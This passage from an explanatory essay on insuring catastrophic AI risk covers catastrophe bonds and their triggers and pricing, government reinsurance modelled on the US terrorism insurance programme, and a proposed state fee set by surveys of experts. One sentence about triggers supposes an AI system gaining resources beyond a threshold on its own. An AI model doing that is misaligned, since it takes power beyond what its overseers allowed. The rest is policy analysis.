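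Because the money is already there, nobody has to worry that the insurer will go bankrupt. The hard part is defining the event that releases it, which bond traders call the trigger. A court award is accurate but can take years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining resources beyond some threshold on its own, would release the money quickly, but it is hard to choose one that reliably means catastrophe. A trigger based on the whole industry's losses avoids arguments about blame, but careful developers then share the cost of a careless one's failure. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by setting the money aside when a technical failure occurs and paying it out once a court has confirmed liability.

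They also estimate the price. If investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and want four to six times that on top because the risk is so uncertain, the developer pays

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the sum covered. They guess that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year. That $50 million would support between $350 million and $500 million of cover, which they think could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion is 0.5% of the trillion-dollar loss.

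The size of the payments also limits their effect on safety. Reti and Weil would charge each developer according to an index of its safety practices, so that safer developers pay less. But a developer that pays $10 million a year can save at most that amount by becoming perfectly safe, and $10 million is only 1% of the expected harm in the running example.

Investors would be poor monitors on their own. They can demand a higher rate or refuse to buy, but they don't send inspectors or suspend cover when a developer ignores a warning. Monitoring would therefore fall to the body that compiles the index, which would lose no money if the index was wrong. Weil makes the same complaint about licensed auditors. The bonds improve on auditors in one way, since investors who distrusted the index could ask for more interest, and developers would have to publish enough information for investors to judge.

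A disaster that triggered the bonds would probably also send technology shares down, so investors would lose on both at once. Investors like hurricane bonds largely because hurricanes don't do that. Reti and Weil answer that investors could bet against technology shares at the same time, and that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, this would be a sign that the danger is greater than developers admit. It might be, but investors might also stay away because they couldn't understand the risk, or because the bonds were too small to be worth studying.

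### The government as reinsurer

Governments can borrow and tax, so they can pay losses that would ruin any insurer. Suppose that in Stetler's layered plan the private cover is $2 billion, the industry pool adds $18 billion and the government reinsures everything above that. After a $1 trillion disaster, the government pays the remaining $980 billion, or 98% of the loss. This cover leaves victims much better off, but unless the government charges developers for it, it gives those who control the danger no added reason to prevent a disaster.

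The public backstop may be most useful after a disaster, because it makes insurers less likely to panic and withdraw their cover. Trout and colleagues warn that if insurers did so, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars.

The United States already has such a promise for terrorism. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, after the September 11 attacks, and in 2019 extended it to the end of 2027. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to business customers. When the Treasury certifies an attack that costs insurers more than $200 million, each insurer pays its own claims up to 20% of the previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of policy. The government pays 80% of claims above that, and the law caps combined payments by insurers and the government at $100 billion a year.

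For example, an insurer that collected $1 billion in premiums and has $500 million in claims pays the first $200 million and 20% of the other $300 million, or $260 million in total. The government pays the remaining $240 million. If the insurer had persuaded its customers to strengthen their buildings and cut the damage by $100 million, it would have saved only $20 million, so its incentive to reduce losses at that level is a fifth of what it would be without the programme.

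Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. The Treasury can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on business policies in general, so the owner of a carefully guarded building helps pay for losses at a badly guarded one. The moral hazard probably does little harm with terrorism, because landlords have little influence over the number of terrorists. It would matter far more with AI, because the developer builds the dangerous system and decides when to release it.

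Withholding the promise of government support wouldn't remove the problem, though. Trout points out that a government can't credibly say it will let a critical industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. People take less care when they expect a bailout, which economists call charity hazard. A developer may already be counting on a bailout, and a formal programme could at least charge it for that protection.

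The terrorism programme has a feature worth copying. The Treasury gives insurers hypothetical disasters and asks them to estimate their total losses from each. Carpenter describes one in which a cyberattack disables several cloud-computing platforms at once, and another in which a bomb in a shipping container destroys much of a port. Like the scenarios at Lloyd's, though, the exercise does not increase the losses insurers would bear in a disaster.

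### A state insurer that charges before the disaster

Trout's 2024 plan goes further by removing private insurers from the largest risks. The state would insure developers directly and charge them according to the danger they pose.

1. The law sets a threshold of computing power. Any developer that trains a model above it has to join.
2. A government agency lists possible disasters and estimates how much harm each would do.
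3. About once a year, the agency surveys experts inside and outside government, including the developers' own. It asks, for example, how likely a particular disaster is if someone trains a model with a given amount of computing power. Each expert also predicts how the others will answer.
4. The agency pays the experts for informative answers, using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum.
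5. It turns the estimates into a scale of fees, which stays fixed until the next survey. A developer pays a fee for each training run.
6. The government spends some of the money on safety research.

The scoring method, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The main part of the score is

log (share who gave the answer ÷ share people predicted would give it)

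Suppose the agency asks 100 experts whether the chance of a disaster is above 1 in 1,000. People predict that 15 will say yes, and 30 do. Those who said yes score log(30/15), or about 0.69, and the 70 who said no score log(70/85), or about −0.19. An expert who thinks the danger is high has some reason to believe that others think so too, and that outsiders underestimate how many. This expert should therefore expect an honest answer to score well, but only if they believe that most of the others will be honest.

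Developers have a reason to lie about the danger, because low estimates mean low fees. Trout suggests paying very large sums for good answers, or leaving out a developer's own answers when the agency sets that developer's fee. He would also have independent experts supply most of the answers, fine anyone who colludes, reward whistleblowers, and ban developers from polling the experts shortly before the survey. But leaving out a developer's own answers would tempt it to exaggerate the danger so that its rivals pay more.

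The fee could give a developer a much stronger incentive to reduce the danger than an insurer has. If the survey put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the agency put the harm at $1 trillion, the fee would be $1 billion. A developer that halved the danger, and convinced the experts that it had, would save $500 million. That is the full benefit to society, and 500 times what the insurer with $2 billion at stake would gain. Trout expects the fee to work better than punitive damages because the developer would see in advance which risks were raising it.

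He also wants some of the fees to pay for research that every developer needs and none wants to fund alone. Developers would contribute to the projects they liked, and the government would top up each project's funding to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project would get $25 million if five developers gave $1 million each, but only $5 million if one developer gave the full $5 million. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but they could exploit it by funding one another's projects or pretending to be several contributors.

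Developers pay the fee before they train the model, so it can apply to extinction, even though neither a government nor an insurer could pay afterwards. Trout concedes that a government couldn't pay, and for extinction the plan is in effect a tax. The fee then depends on a number that nobody knows how to choose. If the agency valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, which is in the range American agencies use when they judge safety rules, a one in a million chance of extinction would call for a fee of $80 billion, which would work as a ban. If the agency left extinction out, the fee would cover only lesser disasters.

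The survey also can't make experts know more than they do. Its scoring rewards honesty, but experts' honest estimates of extinction risk range from well under 5% to more than 50%. Trout says that existing tests of the method agree with the theory and that more tests are needed.

Trout's plan may also repeat a mistake he finds in the government's old nuclear programme. That programme set each plant's fee at its power output times a fixed multiplier, so an owner could lower the fee only by building a smaller reactor. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on "effective compute", meaning the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficient the methods are. If the fee depended only on that, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same for models of the same size. To reward care, the experts would have to see and judge each developer's precautions.

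Politics could also weaken the fee. Owners of old fuel tanks lobbied for state funds that charged everyone about the same, and AI developers have far more money to lobby with. Trout wants the law to expire after a time, or to pass more of the risk to private companies as they become able to carry it. If it expired, Congress would have to vote on renewing the fees, quite possibly after several years when nothing had gone wrong.
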